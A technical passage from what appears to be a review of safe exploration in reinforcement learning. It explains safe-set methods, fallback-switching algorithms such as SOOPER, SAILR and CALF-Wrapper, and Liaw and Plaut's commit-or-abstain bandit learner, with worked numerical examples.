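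The follow-up paper, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), drops the assumption that the machine's movement is known. Its learner keeps a set of all models of the machine that fit the data. A plan must satisfy the constraints and end in the safe region under every one of these models, and it must lead to an informative state under at least one. The learner takes a measurement there if the machine reaches that state, and otherwise learns from the deviation that the model behind the plan was wrong. With high probability, the learner becomes nearly optimal in finite time, in one continuous run and without leaving the permitted states.

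Here, "nearly optimal" means nearly optimal among policies that satisfy the constraints with a small margin, end in the safe region, and are connected to the initial safe policies by a continuous series of other safe policies.

### The better cell beyond the ledge

The robot in the row settles in cell 3 and earns 0.6 per step, three times as much as its fallback. No policy that stays within the reachable safe set earns more. The robot needed about 30 extra steps in cells 1 and 2 for its measurements and lost 0.4 per step there, so its regret against the best reachable policy stays at about 12. The best policy overall drops down the ledge and earns 1.0 per step. Against that policy, the robot loses 0.4 per step, or about 4,000 in a run of 10,000 steps.

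Authors in this field normally use the first comparison. The 2024 paper by Prajapat and colleagues proves that the average regret against the best safely reachable point shrinks in proportion to 1/T. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) also measures regret against the best option in the largest set the learner could safely explore. This comparison tests the algorithm fairly, but the regret can be zero even when the learner cannot safely reach most of the available reward.

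The robot can work out that cell 4 is safe, but not what the reward is there. Murali and colleagues also assume that rewards are smooth, but even if the robot knew that they change by at most 0.4 from one cell to the next, the reward in cell 4 could be anything from 0.2 to 1.0. More data from cells 1 to 3 would not help, because the measurements there would be the same whichever value was true. If the reward were 0.2, the robot would lose 0.4 per step forever by dropping down. The ledge is another one-way door, and a learner that must be certain it can return never goes through one.

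An unsafe region between two safe ones has the same effect. *BOATS* (2024) demonstrates this with SafeOpt, an earlier algorithm that tunes a system's settings and can jump to any setting it has certified as safe. Settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 were safe, and the best setting was 14. SafeOpt started in the lower region and never reached the upper one because it could not certify any setting across the gap.

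Sometimes the learner cannot explore everything on its own side. Prajapat and colleagues describe a pendulum that can turn only counter-clockwise and has an unknown obstacle in its path. The pendulum has to move closer to learn more about the obstacle, and by the time it detects the obstacle, it can no longer stop short of it. Their theorem on full exploration does not cover such systems. Cars, wheeled robots and drones satisfy the theorem's condition because they can make small movements in any direction and undo them.

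Several things can move the limit:

- **A larger starting set.** SafeOpt could have found the setting at 14 if its designers had included some settings near it. In the row, a starting set with a ramp from cell 4 back to cell 1 would let the robot try the drop.
- **Better generalization.** Suppose the score in cell 2 is 0.65. With L = 0.2, the robot can never show that cell 3 scores more than 0.45, even if it measures cell 2 perfectly. If the designers know that L is only 0.1, the bound rises to 0.55 and cell 3 passes.
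- **Observation from a distance.** In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, the learner first rejects a move because it knows of no way back. It sees a return path after exploring elsewhere and then accepts the same move.
- **Outside information.** A mentor who drops down the ledge and stays there gives the robot evidence that no measurement in cells 1 to 3 could provide. The designers could also simply tell it what cell 4 pays.

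*GoSafe* (2021) tests settings that it has not certified, but only from states where a backup policy can take over if the test goes badly. When two safe ranges of settings are separate, the algorithm can find the better one if the machine can return to a safe state from any state it reaches in the test. This method would not help the robot in the row, because no backup policy can climb the ledge.

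### When the smoothness constant is wrong

Suppose the robot assumes L = 0.2, but the score can really change by 0.4 from one cell to the next. After 16 measurements in cell 1, it certifies cell 2 with a lower bound of 0.55. The true score there could be 0.4, in which case the robot would walk into an unsafe cell. The probability δ covers only measurement noise, not a wrong value of L. More measurements in cell 1 would not reveal the error and would only raise the bound for cell 2 towards 0.6.

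Setting the constant L too high makes the robot too cautious instead. If the robot assumes L = 0.4 when the true value is 0.2, it can conclude only that cell 2 scores at least 0.4, even with perfect knowledge of cell 1. It therefore never leaves its fallback and earns 0.2 per step instead of 0.6.

Methods based on Gaussian processes usually also need an upper bound on the score's norm, a number that measures how irregular the score is relative to the statistical model. *PACSBO* (2024) describes the same dilemma for this bound, where too high a value makes the learner overly conservative and too low a value may lead to unsafe exploration. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds it unclear how to derive such a bound in practice, and proposes an algorithm that replaces it with a smoothness constant. An engineer can at least interpret that constant, for example as the steepest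 slope in the area. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes this constant as about as hard to estimate as the norm, and instead estimates the norm from data.

Estimating either number from data brings back the original problem. The learner can measure how quickly the score changes between cells it has visited, but it needs to know how quickly it changes at the edge of the next cell. Measurements taken on a flat plain can't show how steep the cliff at its end is. The estimate is reliable only if the unexplored area resembles the explored one, and the designers have to supply that assumption too.

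*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes numerical experiments in which an invalid norm bound led to significant safety violations. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice if their safety depends on a norm bound.

The successful simulations did not test the methods exactly as the theorems describe them. Turchetta and colleagues, Berkenkamp and colleagues, and Prajapat and colleagues (2024) all set the width of the intervals by hand, because the formulas in their theorems are very cautious. Turchetta and colleagues say they aimed for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run, and they had to tune the statistical model to the terrain. Their rover stayed out of the crater, but the intervals were narrower than their safety proof requires.

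## Switching to the safe policy in mid-run

A learner that certifies every state before entering it depends on assumptions about the states just beyond those it knows. A learner can explore more freely if it runs a learned policy and switches to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the damage within limits. It may then enter states that the fallback would avoid, but at every step it has to judge whether it can continue and still switch in time.

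### A budget for each episode

Wendl and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called SOOPER. Each episode has a budget for expected total cost, with costs discounted in the same way as rewards. SOOPER checks the budget at every step, whereas OptPess-LP picks a policy before the episode and follows it to the end.

To do this, SOOPER has to predict the fallback's cost from any point. It learns a model from all the data so far. For each state and action, the model gives a predicted next state and an uncertainty σ. SOOPER treats any dynamics within a certain multiple of σ of the prediction as plausible. Finding the worst plausible dynamics takes too much computation, so SOOPER simulates the fallback with the predicted next states and adds a penalty proportional to σ to the cost of each step. Wendl and colleagues prove that, if the penalty is large enough, this pessimistic estimate is at least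 as high as the fallback's cost under the worst plausible dynamics.

The learned policy proposes an action at each step. SOOPER then adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and running the fallback from then on. If the sum is below the budget, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise it runs the fallback until the end of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10, the learner has already incurred costs of 6, and discounting has reduced the weight of costs to 0.9. An estimated future cost of 3 then counts as 2.7, for a total of 8.7, so the learner continues. An estimated future cost of 5 counts as 4.5, for a total of 10.5, so the learner switches to the safe policy.

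The handover keeps expected cost within the budget because the learner took its last action only after checking that the sum was below 10, and that sum already allowed for a handover immediately afterwards. The sum is an average over what might happen next. If a car is equally likely to keep its grip, which gives a sum of 8, or to skid, which gives a sum of 11, the sum before the action is 9.5 and the check permits it. If the car skids, the learner hands over and can expect to finish above the budget. SOOPER's guarantee therefore covers only expected cost, as do the guarantees for exploring within a safety margin.

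The rule counts the costs that have actually occurred, so a lucky episode leaves more room for experiments. Better data also leave more room. If 2 of the 4.5 in the example is a penalty for uncertainty, and later data reduce that penalty to 0.5, the estimate falls to 3 and the sum to 9. In a later episode, the learner can then take the action it had to reject.

### Learning to need the fallback less

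SOOPER trains its learned policy in episodes simulated with the model. A simulated episode ends when the switching rule would hand over to the fallback. The policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would still earn.

Suppose a car has to reach a goal behind some tyres, and its fallback takes a long detour. The car has a reward of 15 when the rule hands control to the fallback, which would earn at least 20 more, so the simulated episode scores 35. If another route passes closer to the tyres without triggering a handover and scores 50, training favours that route. If there is no such route, the policy keeps handing over without being penalised. A fixed penalty for each handover, by contrast, could make a useful handover score lower than a poor route that avoids one.

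Wendl and colleagues also tested a version without the early ending on two tasks. In one, a cart has to swing up a pole while staying within part of its track, and the other uses a simulated race car. This version kept incurring high costs in both. With the early ending, costs fell and the learner used its fallback less and less often. Wendl and colleagues explain that, without the ending, the policy gets no signal in the simulation that it would trigger the fallback.

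The early ending does not by itself make the learner collect the data it needs. A good route may fail the check only because the model is uncertain about it, and the learner would then never try it. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus proportional to σ to the simulated reward, which draws the learner to places where it can learn the most. The new data may reveal higher rewards, and they shrink the penalties in the cost estimate, so more policies pass the check. Many earlier methods explored without regard to reward first and pursued reward only afterwards, which allowed arbitrarily poor performance during exploration. In the pole task, regret was lowest with a medium bonus, because a small one left the learner with too few safe policies and a large one made it explore too much.

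### What the theorems require

Under the safety theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- **Calibration.** The true dynamics lie within the model's plausible range for every state and action, in every episode.
- **Smoothness.** The dynamics, rewards and costs change at a bounded rate, and the designers know the bounds. They also know a bound on the norm of the dynamics, a number that is as hard to obtain here as it is for SafeOpt.
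- **Noise.** Random disturbances follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere.
- **A safe fallback.** The fallback stays within the budget from the start of an episode under every model that is plausible at the outset. In addition, its expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy within the budget, from every state.

The proof of safety uses only the fallback's cost from the start of the run, because the switching rule guarantees everything else the proof needs. The requirement on all states is necessary for the second theorem, which is about reward.

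That theorem measures regret against the best policy within the budget. After N episodes, the total is at most on the order of

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ is the largest amount of information that the data could provide about the dynamics. Doubling Γ makes the bound about 11 times as large. The bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly N^(1/7), which is the case for very smooth dynamics, where Γ grows like a power of the logarithm of N. The regret counts every episode, so the learner cannot perform badly for most of the run and make up for it with a good final policy.

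The proof separates two sources of loss. The learner may plan badly because its model is inaccurate, and it may hand over to the fallback when the best policy would have continued. Both losses shrink as the model becomes more certain. The unnecessary handovers disappear at a rate that depends on the margin between the budget and the highest total cost along the best policy's route. Suppose that the cost so far, the next cost and the fallback's true future cost never add up to more than 9 on that route. With a budget of 10, the margin is 1, and the rule interrupts the best policy only where pessimism adds at least 1 to the estimated total. With a smaller margin, the learner must know the dynamics more precisely. The constant in the bound contains the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin can make the bound four times as large.

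The proof also requires the fallback to be random, which rules out one that always does the same thing. When the rule blocks an action of the best policy, the learner gets no data from that action. But if the fallback draws its actions from a bell curve, it sometimes takes nearly the same action by chance, which gives the learner the missing data. This introduces another large constant. For a single control that ranges from −1 to 1, the constant contains a factor of about 3,000 if the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 80 trillion if the standard deviation is 0.25.

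The penalty for uncertainty is similarly extreme in theory. For a machine with four state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, costs of at most 1 per step and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula multiplies the uncertainty σ by about 3,000, even if the plausible range extends only one σ on each side. An uncertainty of 0.0001 at each step would then add about 30 to the estimated cost of an episode. With a budget of 10, the learner would run only its fallback until it knew the dynamics almost perfectly.

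Finally, both theorems require resets. The learner starts every episode in a fresh initial state with a full budget, whereas in a single run it could use that budget only once.

### Simulated robots and a real car

The practical version of SOOPER uses a group of neural networks as its model and takes the disagreement between their predictions as σ. Wendl and colleagues report that this method gave reliable uncertainty estimates, but the theorems do not cover it. Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

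In the main experiment, the learner had to adapt a policy from one simulator to another with different dynamics. The five tasks came from two standard collections, RWRL and SafetyGym, and a race car simulator. They included the pole task and a navigation task with hazard zones and movable vases. Wendl and colleagues trained each fallback on altered dynamics. For the pole task, they varied the pole's length and the motor's strength. The race car's fallback came from a simple simulator that ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground, and the learner then had to drive in a more detailed one.

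The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO and Primal-Dual, which do not guarantee safety during learning. For each task, all four methods started from the same policy, and each experiment used five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five tasks, and no other method that also stayed within the limit reached a higher final reward.

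Further experiments varied the source and quality of the fallback:

- **Offline data.** Wendl and colleagues collected two million state transitions in the navigation task and trained a cautious fallback on them without further interaction. SOOPER improved on it considerably, stayed within the limit and outperformed the other methods.
- **Camera images.** In a version of the pole task, the learner saw only small greyscale pictures. It still respected the limit and came close to optimal performance.
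- **Degrees of caution.** Three fallbacks with different initial rewards all led to optimal performance in a harder navigation task, without a violation.
- **Disturbances.** The learner's actions ranged from −1 to 1, and random errors of up to 0.25 changed them before they took effect. The fallbacks had never experienced such errors, and this kind of noise does not fit the theorem's assumption. Costs stayed within the limit in every task.

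Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car, with 60 control decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions with a fallback from a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward and kept the cost within the limit throughout learning. SOOPER also improved on a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded transitions from the real car (about ten minutes of driving), again within the limit. But the car had collected these recordings while driving with the simulator policy, so someone first had to trust that policy on the real track.

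These results show that the approach can work on problems much larger than those for which most safe exploration theorems are practical. They are weaker evidence that it prevents catastrophes. In simulation, each measured cost is normally an average over 128 runs, which could hide a rare run with a very high cost. On the car, the cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tyre gently and stay within its budget.

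### Judging an action by the risk it adds

SAILR, the earlier algorithm in these comparisons, uses a different switching rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) consider problems in which some states are unsafe and can't be left during the run, such as a walking robot lying on the floor. They measure how unsafe a policy is by its probability of ever reaching such a state, giving less weight to later failures.

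Before each action, SAILR compares the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback with the risk of following the fallback straight away. If the first risk exceeds the second by more than a threshold η, the fallback acts instead. Suppose a robot has a 2 percent risk of falling if it follows the fallback now, and a 3 percent risk if it takes the proposed step first. With a threshold of half a percentage point, SAILR blocks the step.

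The comparison is useful in states where switching to the fallback immediately would not reduce the risk. If the probability of a fall is 60 percent with an immediate switch and 55 percent with the proposed step followed by the fallback, SAILR lets the learner take the step. Switching whenever the risk is high would be the worse choice here. SAILR therefore needs a fallback that is safe from the start of the run, but not necessarily from every state.

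If the risk estimates are conservative, the total risk during training is at most the estimated risk of following the fallback from the start plus η/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a threshold η of 0.01 percentage points per action adds at most one percentage point to the total. These small allowances add up over the steps, whereas SOOPER tracks a single budget for the whole episode.

SAILR also treats an intervention as the end of a training episode, but it gives a fixed reward of −1 instead of the fallback's expected reward. The learner can then use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The final policy works without the fallback and, if training succeeds, is almost as safe, so designers can use a fallback that is only available during training, such as one that needs a lot of computing power. In simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues found that SAILR had far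 fewer unsafe training runs than standard methods.

The guarantee on reward is weaker. If P is the probability that SAILR's rule would at some point override the best policy, with less weight on later overrides, the learned policy's value falls short of the best by at most

2P/(1 − γ) + ε,

where ε is the error that remains after training. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can have a value above 100. If P is 10 percent, the learner may lose up to 20 because of the overrides. If P is 50 percent, the bound reaches 100 and guarantees nothing.

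The learner can therefore approach the best policy only if these overrides become rare. Wagener and colleagues suggest using new data to improve the risk estimates. They also prove that, among the safest rules, a rule based on the safest possible policy leaves the most room for exploration. But they give no conditions under which the overrides disappear, as Wendl and colleagues point out. SOOPER's regret theorem gives such conditions for its own rule, but it relies on assumptions about smoothness and noise that SAILR does not need.

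### Reaching a goal instead of keeping to a budget

Malaniya and colleagues trigger the switch with predicted reward instead of predicted cost. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, pairs its goal-reaching fallback with a learned policy whose training is finished, and neither policy learns during use. The wrapper also uses the learned policy's critic, which was trained to estimate the reward this policy will still collect from each state.

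CALF-Wrapper keeps a reference value, which starts as the critic's estimate for the initial state. If the estimate for the current state is higher than this reference by at least a fixed amount ν, the learned policy acts and the current estimate becomes the new reference. Otherwise, the wrapper chooses randomly between the learned policy and the fallback. The probability of choosing the learned policy may be high at first but has to shrink fast enough to keep the expected number of these random choices of the learned policy finite. Inside the goal region, the fallback normally takes over completely.

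The guarantee holds because the learned policy acts only a finite number of times. Suppose the critic's estimate starts at −200 and cannot exceed 0, and ν is 1. The estimate can then beat its previous best by at least 1 no more than 200 times. If the probability of a random turn starts at 0.9 and falls by 1 percent per step, the expected number of random turns is at most 0.9/0.01, or 90. The learned policy therefore acts at most 290 times on average. The fallback runs alone after the learned policy's last turn, so if the fallback reaches the goal from any state with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the combination does too.

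The argument holds for any learned policy, and even for an inaccurate critic, as long as the critic's estimates have an upper limit. Designers can impose this limit by capping the estimates. In four simulated tasks, including swinging up a pendulum and steering an underwater vehicle around contaminated water, the wrapper could earn good rewards while reaching the goal in every observed run.

The finite number of turns also limits what the method can achieve, because the machine eventually behaves exactly like its fallback. That is fine for a pendulum that has to get upright once and stay there, since the learned policy can get it upright faster or more efficiently. But a machine that runs indefinitely earns an average reward that is, in the limit, no better than the fallback's.

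| Method | When the fallback takes over | What the fallback must do | Reward in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | The cost so far plus the estimated future cost reaches the budget | Meet the budget from the start, and be at least as safe as the best policy from every state | Approaches the best within the budget |
| SAILR | An action adds too much risk | Be safe from the start | Close to the best if the rule would rarely override it |
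| CALF-Wrapper | The predicted reward stops setting new records | Reach the goal from every state | That of the fallback |

### Where a fallback comes from

All three methods assume that a fallback policy already exists, so someone has to build it first. For many machines, engineers can use classical control methods. In the first version of their paper, Malaniya and colleagues mention energy-based controllers and PID controllers, which correct a system using its current error, its accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. Such a controller may reach the goal reliably even if it wastes energy or time.

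For machines that are too complicated for this, designers can train a fallback in a simulator, but they have to allow for the difference between the simulator and reality. Wendl and colleagues did this by training on many variants of the simulator at once and adding a penalty wherever the variants predicted different next states. The policy then avoids manoeuvres whose outcome depends on details the designers are unsure of. This protects the real machine only if the machine's behaviour falls within the range the variants cover.

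If there is no good simulator, designers can use recordings of the machine in operation. They train a model on the recordings and penalise the policy, in both reward and cost, for entering states where the model is uncertain. The resulting fallback stays close to what the recordings cover, but they may contain few of the emergencies it needs to handle.

Designers can also combine several imperfect fallbacks. Wagener and colleagues' theory allows a rule that estimates the risk of each action under every fallback and picks the action with the lowest estimate. A policy that brakes well on a straight road and one that steers well through bends could each compensate for the other's weakness.

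Testing a fallback is difficult if failures are serious. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than one run out of a thousand, testers need about 3,000 runs in a row without a failure. They would also have to start these runs in the states where the learner will later hand over control, which for a race car might be a skid rather than the starting line. They cannot know these states in advance, because a mid-run handover is useful precisely when the learned policy goes where the fallback would not have gone.

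SOOPER replaces part of this testing with calculation. Before the first run, its designers can check whether the fallback's pessimistic cost is within the budget. If the cost is over budget, the fallback may be unsafe or the model may just be too uncertain, and the designers can't tell which from the cost alone. If the cost is within budget, the conclusion that the fallback is safe is only as reliable as the model's calibration.

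### When the fallback is less safe than its designers believe

The theorem's assumption fails most mildly when the fallback meets the budget from the start but has a higher cost than the best policy from some other states. Suppose the car's best route goes through a narrow gap between two tyres and costs 8 in total, with 4 incurred by the middle of the gap. If the fallback satisfies the assumption, its future cost from there is at most 4, so the total is at most 8, which is within the budget of 10. If the fallback would instead swerve in the gap and incur a cost of 7, the total would be 11, so the switching rule would prevent the car from getting that far, even with a perfect model.

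Wendl and colleagues discuss this case in an appendix. SOOPER then converges to the best policy among those that could hand over to the fallback at any step without exceeding the budget. Its regret relative to the best overall policy within the budget may grow linearly. The car stays safe but never uses the gap, just as a learner confined to its reachable safe set never gets the reward beyond a ledge. More data would not help the car, but a better fallback would let it use the gap.

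The problem is worse if the fallback exceeds the budget of 10 from the start. Suppose its true expected cost is 12. A well-calibrated model gives an estimate of at least 12, so SOOPER switches to the fallback at the first step unless the proposed action would bring the estimate below 10. The expected cost after switching is then 12, even though SOOPER detected the danger correctly, because it has no safer policy to switch to.

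Third, the model may underestimate the cost of the fallback in an unfamiliar state. In the earlier example, the learner had accumulated a cost of 6 and continued because the model estimated that the fallback would add 2.7. If the fallback would actually add 6, the total will be 12. This kind of error is probably more common than a random sample of states would suggest, because training favours routes that earn a high reward and pass the check, whether they pass correctly or only because of an error. SOOPER's bonus for uncertainty also leads the learner toward states where the model has had the least data.

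After a handover that does a lot of harm, the learner can use the new data to correct its model. If the harm is only delays or dented bumpers, this may limit the damage to a few episodes over budget, but after a catastrophe there is no later episode in which to use the correction.

SAILR's bound on the learner's risk starts from the estimated risk of the fallback, so if a correct estimate turns out to be 5 percent instead of the expected 1 percent, the bound rises by four percentage points. Errors in the estimates do more harm. If the estimates can be too low by up to 0.1 percentage points per step, the bound rises by 10 percentage points with a discount factor of 0.99. With CALF-Wrapper, a fallback that fails only from a few remote states can become a larger problem. It may never reach those states by itself, but the learned policy can take the machine there before handing over.

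## Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Handing over control partway through a run helps only if the learner can bear the damage done by its last action before the handover. Liaw and Plaut study a learner that has no mentor to ask and for which a single action can do unlimited damage. This learner has to decide before every action whether to act at all.

### Commit or abstain

In each of T rounds, the learner receives an input x, a list of n numbers, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing runs a task policy the learner already has, and its expected reward, r(x), is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The inputs are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and the learner's choices do not affect them.

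An insurer that handles applications automatically fits this description. It can decline an applicant and earn nothing, or insure the applicant using its existing pricing rule. If it insures the applicant, it gains at most the premium, which is 1, but the claims have no upper limit. The input measures how far the applicant differs from the customers the rule was designed for.

Liaw and Plaut place the familiar inputs at the origin and measure how far an input x is out of distribution by its distance from the origin, ‖x‖. They assume that the task policy earns a positive reward on familiar inputs, so r(0) > 0, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The reward for an input at distance 5 therefore can't fall below −5L. Methods that explore within a safety margin assume a limit on the harm of any step, whereas Liaw and Plaut only assume a limit on how fast harm can grow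 with distance.

The learner observes a noisy reward only when it commits, so it learns nothing from abstaining. For example, an insurer that declines an applicant never finds out what that person would have claimed.

Regret is measured against the policy that picks the better of the two actions on every input. The learner can therefore work out when to use its task policy, but it cannot improve that policy. Abstaining must also be harmless on every input, so the method does not apply to problems like the car on the motorway.

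### The cost of committing blindly

Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can make expected regret infinite if the learner commits on the first input regardless of what that input is.

Suppose the expected profit from an applicant at distance x is 1 − x. The first applicant is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, at distance 4 with probability 1/4, at distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Insuring these applicants loses 1, 3, 7 and so on, while declining them would lose nothing. The expected regret from insuring the first applicant is therefore

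1/2 + 3/4 + 7/8 + …,

which grows without limit. Any actual applicant causes a finite loss, but the average over all possible applicants is infinite, and no later profit can make up for that.

The general proof has the same form. With r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, committing on the first input gives an expected regret of at least L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite if the average distance is infinite. Committing with a fixed positive probability, or abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first, does not help, so the learner has to base its decision on how unfamiliar the input is.

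The result depends on inputs whose average distance is infinite. If the average distance is instead 3 and L is 1, a blind first commitment loses 2 or a little more on average, which hardly matters in a long run.

### When every input is unfamiliar

Caution is not enough either. Suppose every input in a run of T rounds is at distance T from the origin. In the good world, committing gives 1 everywhere. In the bad world, it gives 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT for all these inputs. The two worlds agree only at the origin, and the learner never gets an input there.

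The learner sees the same things in both worlds until it first commits, so the probability p that it ever commits is the same in both. If it commits even once in the bad world, it loses at least LT − 1. If it never commits in the good world, it loses T. The expected regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to at least

p(LT − 1) + (1 − p)T,

which is at least the smaller of LT − 1 and T. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the sum is at least 999, so the learner expects to lose about 500 or more in one of the two worlds. The loss grows linearly with T, as it does at the one-way door.

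This argument works only if the distance grows with the length of the run. If every input were at distance 50 and L = 1, one trial would lose at most 49. Over a million rounds, a learner could run several trials with little average loss per round, and would then know whether to commit for the rest of the run.

### A trusted ball divided into bins

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm avoids both problems where it can by experimenting only within a limited distance of the origin. It needs to know T, the smoothness constant L and the size of the noise, and it works as follows:

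1. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin, called the trusted region.
2. It divides this region into cubes, or bins, with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. If an input falls outside the trusted region, it abstains.
4. If the input falls in a bin, it calculates the highest average reward that is plausible there. This is the average of the rewards observed in the bin, plus an allowance for noise, plus L√n·w for differences between inputs in the same bin.
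5. If the result is below zero, it abstains. Otherwise it commits and adds the new reward to the bin's average.

The allowance for noise is proportional to √(ln(2T⁴)/k), where k is the number of earlier commitments in the bin. It is infinite when k = 0, so the learner always commits in an untried bin. Once the learner abstains in a bin, it never commits there again, because it gets no new data that could change the estimate.

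Liaw and Plaut describe their approach as pessimism under uncertainty, but it is pessimistic only at the edge of the ball. Inside the ball, the learner commits to the task policy until it has evidence of harm. This is acceptable because smoothness limits the loss from any one commitment there to about L ln T.

With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8 and each bin is 0.01 wide, which makes about 2,800 bins. Suppose the expected reward for committing is 1 − |x| and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how many times the learner commits in a bin before stopping, if the observed average equals the true average and the noise allowance has its standard constant.

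| Distance of the bin | Expected reward | Commitments before it stops | Total loss in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9 | 2 | 18 |
| 5 | −4 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | −2 | 29 | 58 |
| 2 | −1 | 115 | 115 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 467 | about 230 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | about 13,800 | about 1,400 |

The learner detects severe harm almost immediately, but mild harm takes so long to detect that the total loss is larger. In practice, a bin at distance 1.1 may never get 13,800 inputs, in which case the learner keeps committing there until the run ends, losing only 0.1 each time.

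The learner treats each bin separately, even though smoothness limits how much payoffs can differ between nearby bins. If committing loses 8 at distance 9 and 10 at distance 11, it must lose at least 9 at distance 10 when L is 1, but the learner still tries committing there. In this example, committing once in every harmful bin would lose about 16,400 in total, or 1.6 percent of the maximum possible earnings over a million rounds.

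Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the algorithm ignores this information. They suggest that a bin with a proven positive reward could also justify enlarging the trusted region around it. The learner would then use its measurements to expand that region, as learners with a reachable safe set do. In the published version, the data do not affect the region's size.

### How the regret grows

The theorem bounds the expected regret by a constant times

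(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ describes the size of the noise. The first term covers the harm done inside the ball. The second is the expected number of inputs outside it, because abstaining there can forgo at most 1 each time.

Bin width balances two losses. Narrow bins give the learner more places to test separately, while wide bins mix good and bad inputs, so a bin can look harmless on average even though the learner should abstain on part of it. In one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss from testing is 1/w² and the loss from mixing is wT, where w is the bin width and T is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, both losses are 10,000 at a width of 0.01. At a width of 0.1, the loss from mixing rises to 100,000, and at 0.001, the loss from testing rises to a million.

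The noise could also mislead the learner, but Liaw and Plaut show that all the averages stay within their allowances with probability at least 1 − 1/T. Otherwise, the learner might commit wrongly in every round, but inside the ball it would lose at most about L ln T each time. Because this happens with probability at most 1/T, it adds at most about L ln T to the expected regret over all T rounds.

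For any fixed distribution of inputs, the bound is sublinear, but it says nothing useful until the run is very long. A learner that always abstains has a regret of at most T, and without constants the first term is smaller than T only if

(ln T)^(n+1) < T^(1/(n+2)).

In one dimension, this holds for about 24 million rounds or more. With a million rounds, the first term is about 1.9 million, but a learner that always abstains loses at most a million.

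| Dimensions | Growth of the first term, without logarithms | Rounds until the first term is below T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(2/3) | 2.4 × 10^7 |
| 2 | T^(3/4) | 10^20 |
| 3 | T^(4/5) | 10^39 |
| 5 | T^(6/7) | 10^99 |

With two numbers per input, an insurer handling a thousand applications a second would need about three billion years before the bound improved on the trivial one. Liaw and Plaut describe the dependence on dimension as standard for problems where smoothness is the only structure. They expect more structure to help, for example if only a few combinations of the input numbers affected the reward.

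The second term depends on how common far-off inputs are. If the inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 5, practically none of a million fall outside a radius of 13.8. If the chance of an input beyond distance r is e^(−r/2), about 1,000 fall outside. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve near its centre but has much heavier tails, and its average distance from the centre is infinite. With a scale of 1, it puts about 46,000 of the million inputs (4.6 percent) outside the radius. To halve that share, the run would have to grow from a million rounds to a trillion, because the radius grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

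Designers who know that the tails are heavy can choose a radius that grows faster than ln T, such as T^0.2. For a million rounds, this gives 15.8 instead of 13.8, but for a trillion it gives 251 instead of 27.6. The loss from a single mistake near the edge of the larger ball can then be about nine times as large.

### Simulations in one dimension

In an appendix, Liaw and Plaut compare their algorithm with one that always commits, one that always abstains, and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard algorithm that also divides the inputs into bins but explores without regard to distance. They ran each algorithm ten times with different random seeds, for up to 500,000 rounds. The inputs came from a normal distribution with a variance of 5 or a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1. The reward for committing was either 1 everywhere or 1 − |x|.

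When committing always gave a reward of 1, caution had no benefit, and both Lipschitz UCB1 and the new algorithm did well. When the reward was 1 − |x|, the learner had to learn to commit only when |x| < 1. Always committing did very badly with both kinds of input. Always abstaining did better, but its regret still grew linearly. With bell-curve inputs, the expected loss per round relative to the best policy is about 0.96 for always committing and 0.18 for always abstaining.

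The two learning algorithms differed clearly only with the reward 1 − |x| and Cauchy inputs. Lipschitz UCB1 had very high regret because it also explored on inputs far from the origin. The new algorithm abstained on those inputs and learned where to commit. The number of bins it had identified as harmful rose quickly at first and then levelled off. With Gaussian inputs, Lipschitz UCB1 succeeded without any caution because inputs far from the origin were so rare.

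These runs were far shorter than the 24 million rounds needed for the bound to beat the trivial one, so the algorithm does better in easy cases than its theorem guarantees. But Liaw and Plaut present the simulations as illustrations and say rigorous experimental validation is beyond the paper's scope. They did not compare the algorithm with other cautious learners because they found none that fitted the same problem, and they tested only one-dimensional inputs and two simple reward functions.

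### A loss that a longer run can absorb

Liaw and Plaut concede that no error in their model is irreparable in itself. A loss of 1,000 cancels all the possible reward in a run of 1,000 rounds, but only 0.1 percent of it in a run of a million. The radius of the trusted region also grows with the length of the run, doubling from 13.8 to 27.6 as the run goes from a million rounds to a trillion. The learner takes larger risks in longer runs because it has more time to earn back its losses.

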